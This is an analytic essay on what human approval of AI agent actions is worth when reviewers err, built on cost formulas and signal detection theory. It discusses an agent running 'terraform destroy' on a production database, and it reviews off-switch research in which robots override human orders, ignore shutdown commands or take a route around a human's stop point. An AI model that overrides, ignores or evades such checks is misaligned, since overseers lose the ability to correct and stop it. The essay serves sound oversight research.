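# What Human Approval of AI Agent Actions Is Worth When Reviewers Make Mistakes

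## What an approval step is and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, taking actions as well as producing text. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as one that plans and acts on its own to accomplish a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. An action is any step that has an effect outside the conversation, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system), a payment, an email to a customer or a prescription.

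Many agents stop before some of these actions and ask a person for permission. This pause is the approval step, and the person who answers is the reviewer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the prompt for a shell command shows a short description such as "Run the test suite", the command itself and the question "Do you want to proceed?" According to Anthropic's documentation, answering "Yes" lets the command run. Another option approves the command and saves a rule that lets similar commands run without a prompt. If the user answers "No" and gives a reason, the agent receives the reason and continues working. A "No" without a reason usually stops the agent's turn.

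Reviewers see only some of what an agent does. In Manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, but it runs commands that only read files without asking. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) treats this arrangement as a general design pattern in which software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and leaves the rest to a person. Asking too often causes approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many requests, while asking too rarely lets through actions that do irreversible damage.

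Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a second model would review most actions in place of the user, partly because users were approving 97% of permission prompts. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers use).

### Four outcomes

Suppose a coding agent asks to run a command that resets a database. This is routine on a developer's test copy, but on the live database it destroys customers' records. The command can be identical in both cases, because a separate configuration file determines which database it reaches. Prisma, which makes database software, cites an incident in which a request to an agent about a single field ended with 87 deleted tables because the configuration file pointed to the live database.

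An action is bad if a reviewer with full knowledge of its effects should reject it, and sound if that reviewer should approve it. Reviewers rarely have full knowledge, so they can approve bad actions or reject sound ones.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad action** (the reset would hit the live database) | Bad action rejected: the records survive | Bad action approved: the records are gone |
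| **Sound action** (the reset would hit a test copy) | Sound action rejected: useful work stops or slows | Sound action approved: the work continues |

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 requests to reset a database, and 10 of them are bad. The base rate *p*, the share of reviewed actions that are bad, is then 1%. If the reviewer rejects 7 of the 10 bad requests, the catch rate *h* is 70%, and the false-approval rate, 1 − *h*, is 30%. If the reviewer also rejects 99 of the 990 sound requests, the false-rejection rate *f* is 10%. Because *h* is measured over the 10 bad requests and *f* over the 990 sound ones, only 7 of the reviewer's 106 rejections are correct.

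Three further quantities are measured in dollars. *L* is the loss if a bad action runs, here $5,000 for restoring the data and for the hours of downtime. *B* is the benefit lost if the reviewer rejects a sound action. It is set at $50, since the agent or the developer can usually find another way to do the work. *c* is the cost of one review, here $5 for the reviewer's time reading the request and the disruption to their other work. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for deciding when an agent should interrupt its user, counts interruption and questioning as separate costs, but this example combines them.

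### The perfect reviewer

The usual case for an approval step imagines a reviewer who rejects every bad action and approves every sound one, so that *h* is 1 and *f* is 0. Without any review, each action carries an expected loss of *p* times *L*. With the perfect reviewer that loss disappears, and only the cost of looking remains. The check is therefore worth

*pL* − *c*

per action. In the example this is 1% of $5,000 minus $5, or $45 per request, and $45,000 over the 1,000 requests. Review pays for itself when *p* exceeds *c*/*L*. Here *c*/*L* is 0.1%, so a perfect reviewer would be worth having even if only one reset in 500 were bad.

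W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician of quality control, set out a similar rule for incoming factory parts in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. As Baudin (2017) recounts, the rule is to inspect every part if the share of defective parts is greater than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective part into production, and to inspect none if it is smaller. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* calls this the all-or-none rule and lists the conditions for using it, including that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves.

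An agent's designers can often estimate the risk of each action separately, so they can require review for only the riskier ones. The review threshold is the estimated risk above which an action goes to a person instead of running immediately. With a perfect reviewer, the best threshold is *c*/*L*.

Published rules for agents only partly resemble this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent ask for help if its estimated chance of success falls below a fixed level, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents and people, requires approval for irreversible steps such as deleting a database or transferring funds. Asking about every irreversible action makes sense if irreversibility is a proxy for a very large *L*. At a loss of $5 million and a review cost of $5, the threshold is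 one in a million, and nobody can estimate risks that finely. A single confidence level for everything else is harder to defend. An agent that asks only when its chance of success drops below 90% is using a threshold of 10%, which suits actions with an *L* of about $50 but is a hundred times too high for the $5,000 database reset.

*B* does not appear in the benchmark because a perfect reviewer never stops sound work. One more review therefore never costs more than *c*, so a company that is unsure about the risk of an action can send it to a person and lose at most $5. This is probably why adding an approval step feels so safe.

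That comfort depends on three assumptions:

- The reviewer does not err.
- The reviewer's errors are unrelated to the agent's.
- The reviewer's accuracy does not depend on how many actions, or which ones, the agent sends for review.

A reviewer who never errs meets the other two conditions automatically. They start to matter once someone makes the benchmark more realistic by assuming a constant catch rate of, say, 70%. That rate is an average over many kinds of bad action. If an agent tends to go wrong where the evidence is misleading, the same evidence may mislead the reviewer, which would make the catch rate on that agent's mistakes lower than the average. The rate may also fall as the approval volume *n*, the number of actions a reviewer must decide on in a given period, rises. A catch rate measured at ten requests a day is weak evidence of the same reviewer's rate at two hundred.

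### A check that failed

In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs a platform for data-engineering courses, lost the platform's production database to a command he had seen before it ran. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. According to his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he had moved to a new laptop without that file, so Terraform began rebuilding everything from scratch. He noticed that the long list of new resources made no sense and stopped the agent. He then told it to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied over his old state file and did not notice that the agent had unpacked it over the current one. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be cleaner than deleting items one at a time. Grigorev thought this "looked logical".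 The command deleted the database, the network around it and the automatic backups.

Grigorev had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, so no formal request appeared. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that some coders prefer fewer interruptions, partly to save time. But a prompt probably would not have saved the database. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said that he saw the command and did not stop it, because he did not know that the state file had changed. A prompt showing only the two-word command would have given him no new information. He teaches Terraform, so he could understand the command, but the agent's explanation did not mention the changed state file.

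The evening shows why a single label such as "careful reviewer" is of little use. Grigorev caught one bad action and approved a worse one about an hour later. He had earlier rejected the agent's sound advice to keep the new project's infrastructure separate, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The evening also shows how uncertain *L* can be. Amazon's cloud division found a hidden copy of the database and restored it after 24 hours, and the faster support Grigorev bought added about 10% to his bill. Without that copy, he might have lost two and a half years of students' work.

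### How much rests on the reviewer

Governments already rely on people to catch such errors. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of this oversight as reducing the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 41 policy documents from around the world, which found calls to limit fully automated decisions and preserve human discretion.

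Oversight in this sense includes watching a system over time and redesigning it when it goes wrong, as well as answering "Yes" or "No" to a prompt. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight, which also apply to a single prompt: the person must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be able to stay focused on the task and act on a decision, and want to reduce the risk. An approval prompt guarantees only the power to say no. Grigorev had that power and presumably wanted to keep his database. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

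Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that governance frameworks assume oversight is feasible without examining what it looks like in practice. The 17 experienced developers they interviewed restricted agents in advance, planned with them, watched them work and reviewed the results afterwards, but settled for efficient oversight over perfect oversight. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. But these were heavy users of agents at well-resourced firms, and less experienced users are unlikely to be stricter.

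Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that companies now build and deploy agents in ways that wear down the people who oversee them.

The argument is partly about a single working session, in which a user has to pursue a goal while judging every step the agent proposes. The material for that judgement (plans, reasoning, tool calls, output) arrives faster than anyone can read it. Under this load people fall back on quick habits, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The argument is also about months and years, over which a person who delegates the work practises it less and becomes worse at judging it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system can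 do, the less ready its operator is to step in when it fails. If both effects are real, *h* falls during a session and also over the longer term as the reviewer's skill fades.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on people's judgements of their output, and may treat a user's approval as a sign of success. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a plan because its explanation reads well. Training on those approvals would favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed explanations, which the next reviewer would check even less closely. In that case *h* would depend partly on the agent, and a low catch rate would contribute to a further fall. Their support for this loop comes from related findings, such as users' preference for chatbots that flatter them.

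The evidence for the rest is uneven. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues bear directly on agents, though Passi is an author of both papers. Other evidence is less direct, such as a study Mitchell and colleagues cite that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is quite different from deciding whether to approve a database command.

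They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, they argue, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as the plan unfolds. This is a good reason to think the task is harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. They partly accept that better explanations and logs would help, but add that explanations can be wrong or can lead a reviewer to settle on an opinion too early. They argue that the case for better-aligned AI making oversight unnecessary relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on the preferences of worn-out reviewers would build the reviewers' weaknesses into the system.

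Mitchell and colleagues still do not recommend abolishing approval steps. They want developers to make reviewers think before they approve and to group related actions together, and they want employers to provide breaks, rotation and practice without AI. They do not estimate how far the catch rate falls. In the database example, a drop from 95% to 90% would matter little, while a drop to 10% would remove most of the check's benefit.

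## What a check is worth when the reviewer makes mistakes

The database reviewer in the earlier example rejects 7 of the 10 bad resets, saving $5,000 each, or $35,000 in total. Rejecting 99 sound requests costs $50 each, or $4,950, and the 1,000 reviews cost $5,000. That leaves $25,050, or about $25 a request, compared with $45 for a perfect reviewer.

### When unreviewed actions run

The same subtraction works for any numbers. If an action runs without review, its expected loss is *pL*. If a reviewer looks at it first, the action may be bad and the reviewer may approve it anyway, which costs *p*(1 − *h*)*L* on average. It may also be sound and the reviewer may reject it, which costs (1 − *p*)*fB*. The review itself costs *c* in every case. The value of the check is the loss without it minus the loss with it:

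*V* = *phL* − (1 − *p*)*fB* − *c*

The term *phL* is the loss the reviewer prevents, and (1 − *p*)*fB* is the useful work the reviewer stops by mistake. When *h* = 1 and *f* = 0, the formula becomes *pL* − *c*, the value of a perfect check. The formula treats *h* and *f* as fixed, but they depend on the reviewer's skill and readiness to reject. They may also get worse as requests pile up, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) assumes in its model of a tiring reviewer.

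Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers' invoices. One payment in 100 is bad, perhaps because the invoice is fake. A bad payment that goes through loses the company $10,000 if the invoice is large and $200 if it is small. Holding up a sound payment costs $20 in staff time and late fees, and each review costs $1. The reviewer catches 60% of bad payments and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones.

For the large invoices, a perfect reviewer would be worth $99 a payment. A fallible reviewer prevents $60 of expected loss, mistakenly blocks 99 cents' worth of sound work and costs $1, so the check is worth about $58. That is about two-fifths less than with a perfect reviewer, but the check is still well worth paying for.

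For the small invoices, a perfect reviewer would be worth only $1 a payment. The fallible one prevents $1.20 of loss per payment but costs $1.99, of which $0.99 comes from wrong rejections and $1 from reviewing. The company therefore loses about $0.80 on each check and would do better to let these payments go through without review.

### The break-even base rate

Setting *V* to zero and solving for *p* gives the base rate above which review pays:

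*p*\* = (*fB* + *c*) / (*hL* + *fB*)

For a perfect reviewer, the break-even rate is *c*/*L*, the threshold from the benchmark. Wrong rejections raise it by adding to the cost of each review. In the invoice example, they add *fB* = $1, which doubles that cost. Missed bad payments raise the rate again, because the reviewer recovers only 60% of *L*. Together, these errors multiply the break-even rate by about 3.3, from 0.01% to 0.033% for large invoices and from 0.5% to about 1.7% for small ones. The actual base rate of 1% is still far above break-even for large invoices but is now below it for small ones. A company that used *c*/*L* would review the small invoices and lose money on average.

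Recent work on when agents should hand a decision over uses both versions. Under the *c*/*L* rule in *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a language model should pass a task to a person if its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the cost of an error. The person cannot be wrong in this setup, because the correct answer is whatever the person prefers. That assumption is reasonable for hotel bookings but poor for database commands.

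*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for mistakes, but represents them with a single number, the chance *r* that a field in a document is wrong after review. Review is then worthwhile only if *p* exceeds *r* + *c*/*L*. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a rule of the same form for a junior AI agent that can pass its work to a more reliable senior.

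Under these rules, some checks aren't worth making however high the stakes, which seems to contradict the formula for *V*. As *L* grows, *c*/*L* approaches zero but *r* stays the same. If 2% of fields are wrong after review, reviewing fields that were wrong only 1% of the time adds errors. The results differ because a reviewer who "corrects" a figure that was right creates an error as costly as the one the review was meant to catch, so *B* is as large as *L*. With the invoice reviewer's error rates, a check of 1,000 fields would fix 6 errors and introduce about 50. High stakes favour review only where stopping a sound action costs much less than running a bad one.

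### Which error matters more

Raising the catch rate by one percentage point is worth *pL*/100, which is $1 a payment for the large invoices and 2 cents for the small ones. Lowering the false-rejection rate by one point is worth about 20 cents a payment for both. So a company trying to improve its review should work on the catch rate for large payments, where a point is worth five times as much, and on false rejections for small payments, where a point is worth ten times as much. The two improvements are worth the same when *L* is $1,980.

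On small invoices, a reviewer who caught every bad payment would be worth only one cent per payment if the rate of wrong rejections stayed at 5%. A reviewer who still caught only 60% of bad payments but never rejected a sound one would be worth 20 cents per payment.

With *f* at 5%, the check breaks even on large invoices at a catch rate of 2%, compared with 99.5% on small ones. A reviewer who caught only one bad payment in ten would still be worth $8 a payment, because they would prevent $10 of the $100 expected loss, while reviewing and wrong rejections cost $2. But the other $90 of expected loss would remain.

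That 2% looks suspicious, because a reviewer who rejects 2% of bad payments and 5% of sound ones is worse than one who rejects at random. Someone with no skill who decided each large payment by tossing a coin would be worth about $39 a payment. Letting a large payment run carries an expected loss of $100, while holding it costs at most $20, so stopping almost any of them saves money. Before crediting the reviewer, the company should ask whether these payments ought to run without review.

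### When unreviewed actions are blocked

Suppose instead that nothing runs unless a person approves it. The reviewer's job is now to let sound actions through. Without a reviewer the company loses (1 − *p*)*B*, the benefit of all the sound actions. With one, it bears the same costs of review as before. The value of the check against blocking everything is therefore

*V*(block) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *p*(1 − *h*)*L* − *c*

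The check adds value when the reviewer approves a sound action. Each bad action the reviewer approves now reduces that value, because the action would not have run without the check.

A perfect reviewer is worth $18.80 a payment on both large and small invoices, because no bad payment gets through and the value doesn't depend on *L*. The fallible reviewer is worth about $17 a payment on small invoices. On large ones, the reviewer releases $18.81 of useful work but lets through $40 of expected loss, so the check is worth about −$22. With the same error rates, reviewing the large invoices is worth either $58 or −$22 a payment, depending on what would have happened without the review.

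Expected cost per payment, at a base rate of 1%:

| | Large invoices (*L* = $10,000) | Small invoices (*L* = $200) |
|---|---|---|
| Run everything | $100.00 | $2.00 |
| Fallible reviewer | $41.99 | $2.79 |
| Block everything | $19.80 | $19.80 |
| Perfect reviewer | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The fallible reviewer is not the cheapest option in either column. Blocking beats review once *p* rises above

((1 − *f*)*B* − *c*) / ((1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *f*)*B*)

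which is about 0.45% for large invoices and 18% for small ones. Review is therefore the best choice for large invoices only if between 0.033% and 0.45% of them are bad. With a perfect reviewer the range would run from 0.01% to 95%.

Medicine has used this pair of thresholds for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived them for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat without testing. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) works through the algebra, and its results match the two formulas here if disease stands for a bad action and treatment for blocking it. A doctor orders an imperfect test only when the result could sensibly change the treatment, and by the same reasoning an approval prompt is worth showing only when the reviewer's answer could sensibly change whether the action is blocked.

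The case for blocking the large invoices depends heavily on *B*, the cost of blocking a sound payment. Twenty dollars is plausible if an employee can make the payment safely by hand. If the cost were more than about $44, for example because suppliers stopped delivering, using the fallible reviewer would be better than blocking all the large invoices.

Companies can also have software block some actions and run others automatically. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) compares such a system with one in which people review every transaction. Each fraud that the software approves counts against automation, weighted by the chance that a reviewer would have caught it. Each fraud that the software blocks counts in automation's favour, weighted by the chance that a reviewer would have missed it. The comparison leaves out legitimate transactions that reviewers wrongly reject,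 so it probably makes full review look better than it is.

### The off-switch game

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, arrived at nearly the same arithmetic by asking when a machine built to serve a person has reason to let that person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game with one robot and one human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot aims to maximise the human's benefit, but only the human knows how good or bad the action is. Switching off is worth zero.

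In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth illustrates the game with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an assistant that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as the assistant can tell, the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

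Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result that, if the person never errs, asking is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad. Even a robot that is highly confident in an action gains by asking. In a version of the hotel example where the value runs from −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, yet asking has an expected value of 40.5, compared with 40 for booking without asking.

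The advantage is small, though, and the proof assumes a reviewer who makes no mistakes (*h* = 1 and *f* = 0). Neth gives Alice the same small chance of sending the wrong answer whether the hotel is good or bad for her. In the terms used here, *p* is 10%, *L* is 5, *B* is 45, and asking is free. The value of asking is then 0.5 minus 41 times the error rate, which reaches zero at an error rate of about 1.2%. Above that rate, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

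*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that the robot's choice depends only on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. Subtracting the value of acting from the value of asking gives *phL* − (1 − *p*)*fB*, which is *V* without the cost of review. Subtracting the value of switching off from the value of asking gives the block-by-default formula, again without *c*. The robot has a reason to ask only if both differences are positive. With the invoice reviewer, it would switch itself off when faced with a large payment. It would ask about a small one, for an expected gain of 21 cents, because the game leaves out the $1 cost of review.

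That omission matters in practice. The post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines the wider framework behind the game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine learns a person's goals by interacting with them. It gives the example of a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion, which would be safe but practically useless. The post also notes that people judge short, simple steps more accurately than long plans, but splitting a plan into steps multiplies the number of questions, so *h* may improve while total *c* grows. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes these burdens in a later model, in which the agent chooses whether to ask and the person chooses whether to look.

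### How the person errs

Neth's Alice errs at the same rate whatever is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume a "noisily rational" person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. This person approves an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*U*/β)), where β measures how noisy the person's choices are. At β = 20, the person approves an action worth 20 about 73% of the time and one worth −20 about 27% of the time. For actions worth 200 or −200, the person almost never errs.

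Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when asking such a person is best. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, asking is best as long as the size of μ is at most σ²/(2β). If μ is 10 and σ is 20, the robot should ask anyone whose β is 20 or less. If the robot's uncertainty halves, so that σ is 10, the limit on the reviewer's noise, β, falls to a quarter of what it was, or 5. A person with a β of 5 approves an action worth 20 about 98% of the time.

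Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme case of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car can be quite sure of what it should do and the toddler is a very poor judge of its driving. Overconfident robots are hard to correct, but the researchers do not recommend making robots as uncertain as possible to keep them deferential, since a robot with no idea what people want cannot pick useful actions to propose.

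The assumption that reviewers make fewer errors as the stakes rise seems too optimistic for people reviewing agents. Alexey Grigorev let through the most damaging command of the evening because he did not know that a file had changed, and higher stakes would not have made him aware of the change.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models this problem with a person and an AI assistant who each know something the other does not. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code written for version 1.0 is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Running code written for version 2.0 is worth 5 on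 version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer.

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. Although perfectly rational, the person rejects half of the bad actions and half of the sound ones, which is no better than chance. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because the person learns from being asked which code is about to run. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information makes it best for the assistant to ask less often, although extra information never lowers the total payoff.

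### Obedience to imperfect people

When a reviewer says "No" in an approval step, the agent normally has to obey. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask what happens if it doesn't have to. In their model, a human gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot can follow it or do something else. The human knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot uses the orders to estimate the human's preferences, then picks the action that best fits that estimate. Milli and colleagues call the extra value over plain obedience the autonomy advantage.

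If the robot's model of the human is correct, this advantage is never negative. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. With a fallible human, it gradually learns to obey only the orders that are right. The more the human errs, the larger the advantage eventually becomes, though it takes longer to appear because bad orders are poor evidence of what the human wants. A robot that always obeys therefore can't do better than the human's decisions, just as an agent bound by a reviewer's "No" is limited by the quality of the reviewer's decisions.

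A robot like this can consult a person and then override the answer. In Neth's hotel example with an error rate of 2%, the assistant would book the hotel whichever answer it received, so listening to Alice does no harm but gives her no control.

Milli and colleagues tested how well the result holds when the robot's model is wrong. In their simulations, the robot chose among 10 actions described by 10 features, which are properties the human might care about. A robot that tracked extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it should have been but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A robot that lacked some of the features was less obedient than it should have been and sometimes did worse than it would have by following every order.

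Misjudging how often the human errs also changes the choices of the theoretically best robot. It does not change the choices of a simpler robot that adopts whichever preferences make the orders so far most probable, because the misjudgement rescales that robot's estimates without changing which action ranks highest. Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order (ten in the simulations) and checks how well its model fits, then goes on obeying if the fit is poor. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

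### When the machine misjudges human error

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a machine's readiness to ignore a fallible person's shutdown command is desirable or a flaw. It cites Milli and colleagues for the view that it is desirable, and Ryan Carey for the view that it is a flaw. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that the proofs assume the machine has a sound picture of human preferences, so they fail exactly when people need an off switch.

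In Carey's example, a programming error gives the robot a reward function with the wrong sign in 10% of cases. Half of those cases lead to a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5, while the most anyone can gain in the game is 2. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that continuing is best and ignores the command, even though it assumes that the human errs less than 1% of the time. In the value formula, the faulty robot has set *p* to zero, so it treats every check as worthless, however good the reviewer is.

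Neth makes the related objection that if people sometimes give the wrong answer, whether a machine should defer depends on its starting estimate of what they want. The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to avoid the need to specify human preferences correctly in advance, but specifying a correct starting estimate is presumably just as hard. Neth grants that ignoring Alice looks reasonable if the assistant's estimate is reasonable. Ignoring people looks much worse if a machine is confident in a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

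A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that human error does little harm if the machine knows exactly how people err, and that the danger comes from a wrong model of their errors. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it requires precise knowledge of error rates. In the hotel example, the decision depends on whether Alice errs more than 1.2% of the time, and few organisations know their reviewers' error rates to within ten percentage points.

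Carey proposes taking the decision away from the machine. If ordinary code forces the robot to shut down on command, whatever it calculates, a sensible human policy in the example earns 0.9 on average. Carey wants this module to be small enough for engineers to verify, so that it works even when the rest of the system is faulty. A permission prompt enforced by software outside the model is such an override. It makes the reviewer's wrong rejections binding along with the right ones, so the full loss (1 − *p*)*fB* applies again. The override also works only if the agent cannot go around it. In another of Carey's games, the faulty robot can take a route that avoids the point where the human could stop it, and the average result is negative again.

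## How skill and readiness to reject set a reviewer's error rates

The invoice reviewer catches 60% of bad payments and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, but both rates can change. If the finance director warns of a wave of fake invoices, the same person will probably reject more payments of both kinds. Signal detection theory separates two factors that determine these rates: how well a person can tell bad cases from sound ones, and how much evidence the person needs before rejecting. According to *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000), engineers developed the theory in 1954 to measure how well electronic receivers detect noisy radio signals, and psychologists soon extended it to human perception.

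### Evidence and a cut-off

Suppose everything the reviewer notices about a payment, such as an unfamiliar bank account or a missing order number, adds up to a single amount of evidence that something is wrong. Bad payments produce more evidence than sound ones on average, but the amounts overlap because some sound payments look odd and some fake invoices look genuine. The reviewer chooses a cut-off, *k*, called the criterion, and rejects every payment with more evidence than that.

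In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence in each group follows a bell curve, and both curves have the same spread. If evidence is in units of that spread (standard deviations) and the average sound payment sits at zero, the average bad payment sits at *d′*, the reviewer's sensitivity. The two rates are then

*h* = Φ(*d′* − *k*) and *f* = 1 − Φ(*k*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The invoice reviewer's *f* of 5% puts the cut-off at 1.64, because 5% of the curve lies above that point. An *h* of 60% puts the average bad payment 0.25 above the cut-off. The reviewer's *d′* is therefore about 1.9.

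A reviewer's sensitivity (*d′*) depends on what the approval screen shows as well as on the reviewer's skill. If the screen had shown only the words `terraform destroy`, even an expert like Alexey Grigorev would have had a *d′* of zero.

The share of correct decisions is a poor substitute for *d′*. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people who try to recognise faces they saw earlier, mixed with an equal number of new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old, so 84% of the answers are correct. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes half of the new ones for old, so 74% are correct. Both have a *d′* of about 2, but the second person is readier to call a face familiar. A manager who ranked reviewers by their share of correct decisions could easily mistake that readiness for a lack of skill.

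### Why strictness cannot improve both rates

If the invoice reviewer lowers the cut-off, *h* and *f* both rise. Catching 80% of bad payments instead of 60% would mean wrongly rejecting about 15% of sound ones instead of 5%. To catch 80% and keep *f* at 5%, the reviewer would need a *d′* of about 2.5, which takes better information or more skill.

Plotting *h* against *f* for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the reviewer approves everything, and ends at the top right, where the reviewer rejects everything. For a reviewer with no skill, the curve is a straight diagonal line because *h* always equals *f*. The larger *d′* is, the more the curve bulges towards the top left corner, which represents a reviewer who makes no errors.

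*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the trade-off with breast X-rays. A radiologist who acts when the chance of cancer is above 5% might find 80% of cancers and raise a false alarm for 20% of healthy women. Acting at 2% might raise those figures to 95% and 50%. The radiologist's skill, measured by *d′*, is nearly the same in both cases (1.68 and 1.64), but the lower threshold would find 15 more of every 100 cancers and raise 30 more false alarms per 100 healthy women.

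### The best criterion

Which point on the curve is best depends on the stakes. If the reviewer lowers the cut-off slightly, a few more payments of each kind fall above it. The gain is *pL* times the height of the bad payments' curve at the cut-off, and the cost is (1 − *p*)*B* times the height of the sound payments' curve there. The reviewer should keep lowering the cut-off until the two are equal. At that point the ratio of the heights is

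β\* = (1 − *p*)*B* / (*pL*)

The ratio of heights is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely this amount of evidence is when the payment is bad than when it is sound. The reviewer should reject whenever this ratio exceeds β\*. The cost of review, *c*, does not affect this decision because the company has already paid it before the reviewer decides. When the spreads are equal, the best cut-off is *d′*/2 + ln(β\*)/*d′*.

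For the large invoices, β\* is $19.80 divided by $100, or about 0.2. The reviewer should reject a payment even if the evidence is almost five times as likely to appear with a sound payment as with a bad one. For the small invoices, β\* is 9.9, so the reviewer should reject only if the evidence is about ten times as likely to appear with a bad payment. Swets and colleagues put the likelihood ratios people use in practice between about 1/5 and 5, so the criterion for large invoices is at the edge of the usual range and the one for small invoices is well outside it.

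The value of the check per payment, for a reviewer with a *d′* of 1.9:

| Cut-off *k* | Catch rate *h* | False-rejection rate *f* | Large invoices | Small invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 99.8% | 84% | $82 | −$15.66 |
| 0.10 (best for large) | 96% | 46% | $86 | −$8.22 |
| 0.95 | 83% | 17% | $78 | −$2.73 |
| 1.64 (the reviewer's own) | 60% | 5% | $58 | −$0.79 |
| 2.16 (best for small) | 40% | 2% | $38 | −$0.51 |

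The reviewer's own cut-off would be right if a bad payment cost about $530, so it is far too high for the large invoices and a little too low for the small ones. Lowering the cut-off to 0.10 for large invoices raises the value of the check from $58 to $86 without any gain in skill. The expected cost of reviewing a large payment falls from $41.99 to about $13.70, which is now less than the $19.80 cost of blocking them all.

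This reviewer would hold up nearly half of all large payments, and about 98 of every 100 rejections would be wrong. That is tolerable only if each delay still costs $20 when delays are this frequent, and suppliers might well lose patience before delays become that common.

A well-chosen criterion can still produce a large number of false alarms. Swets and colleagues cite a detector of plastic explosives, considered by the US Federal Aviation Administration, with a catch rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was estimated to raise 5 million false alarms for each bomb it found, which implies about one bomb in 95 million bags. By the formula for β\*, its criterion would be the best if a missed bomb cost $475 million and a false alarm cost $5.

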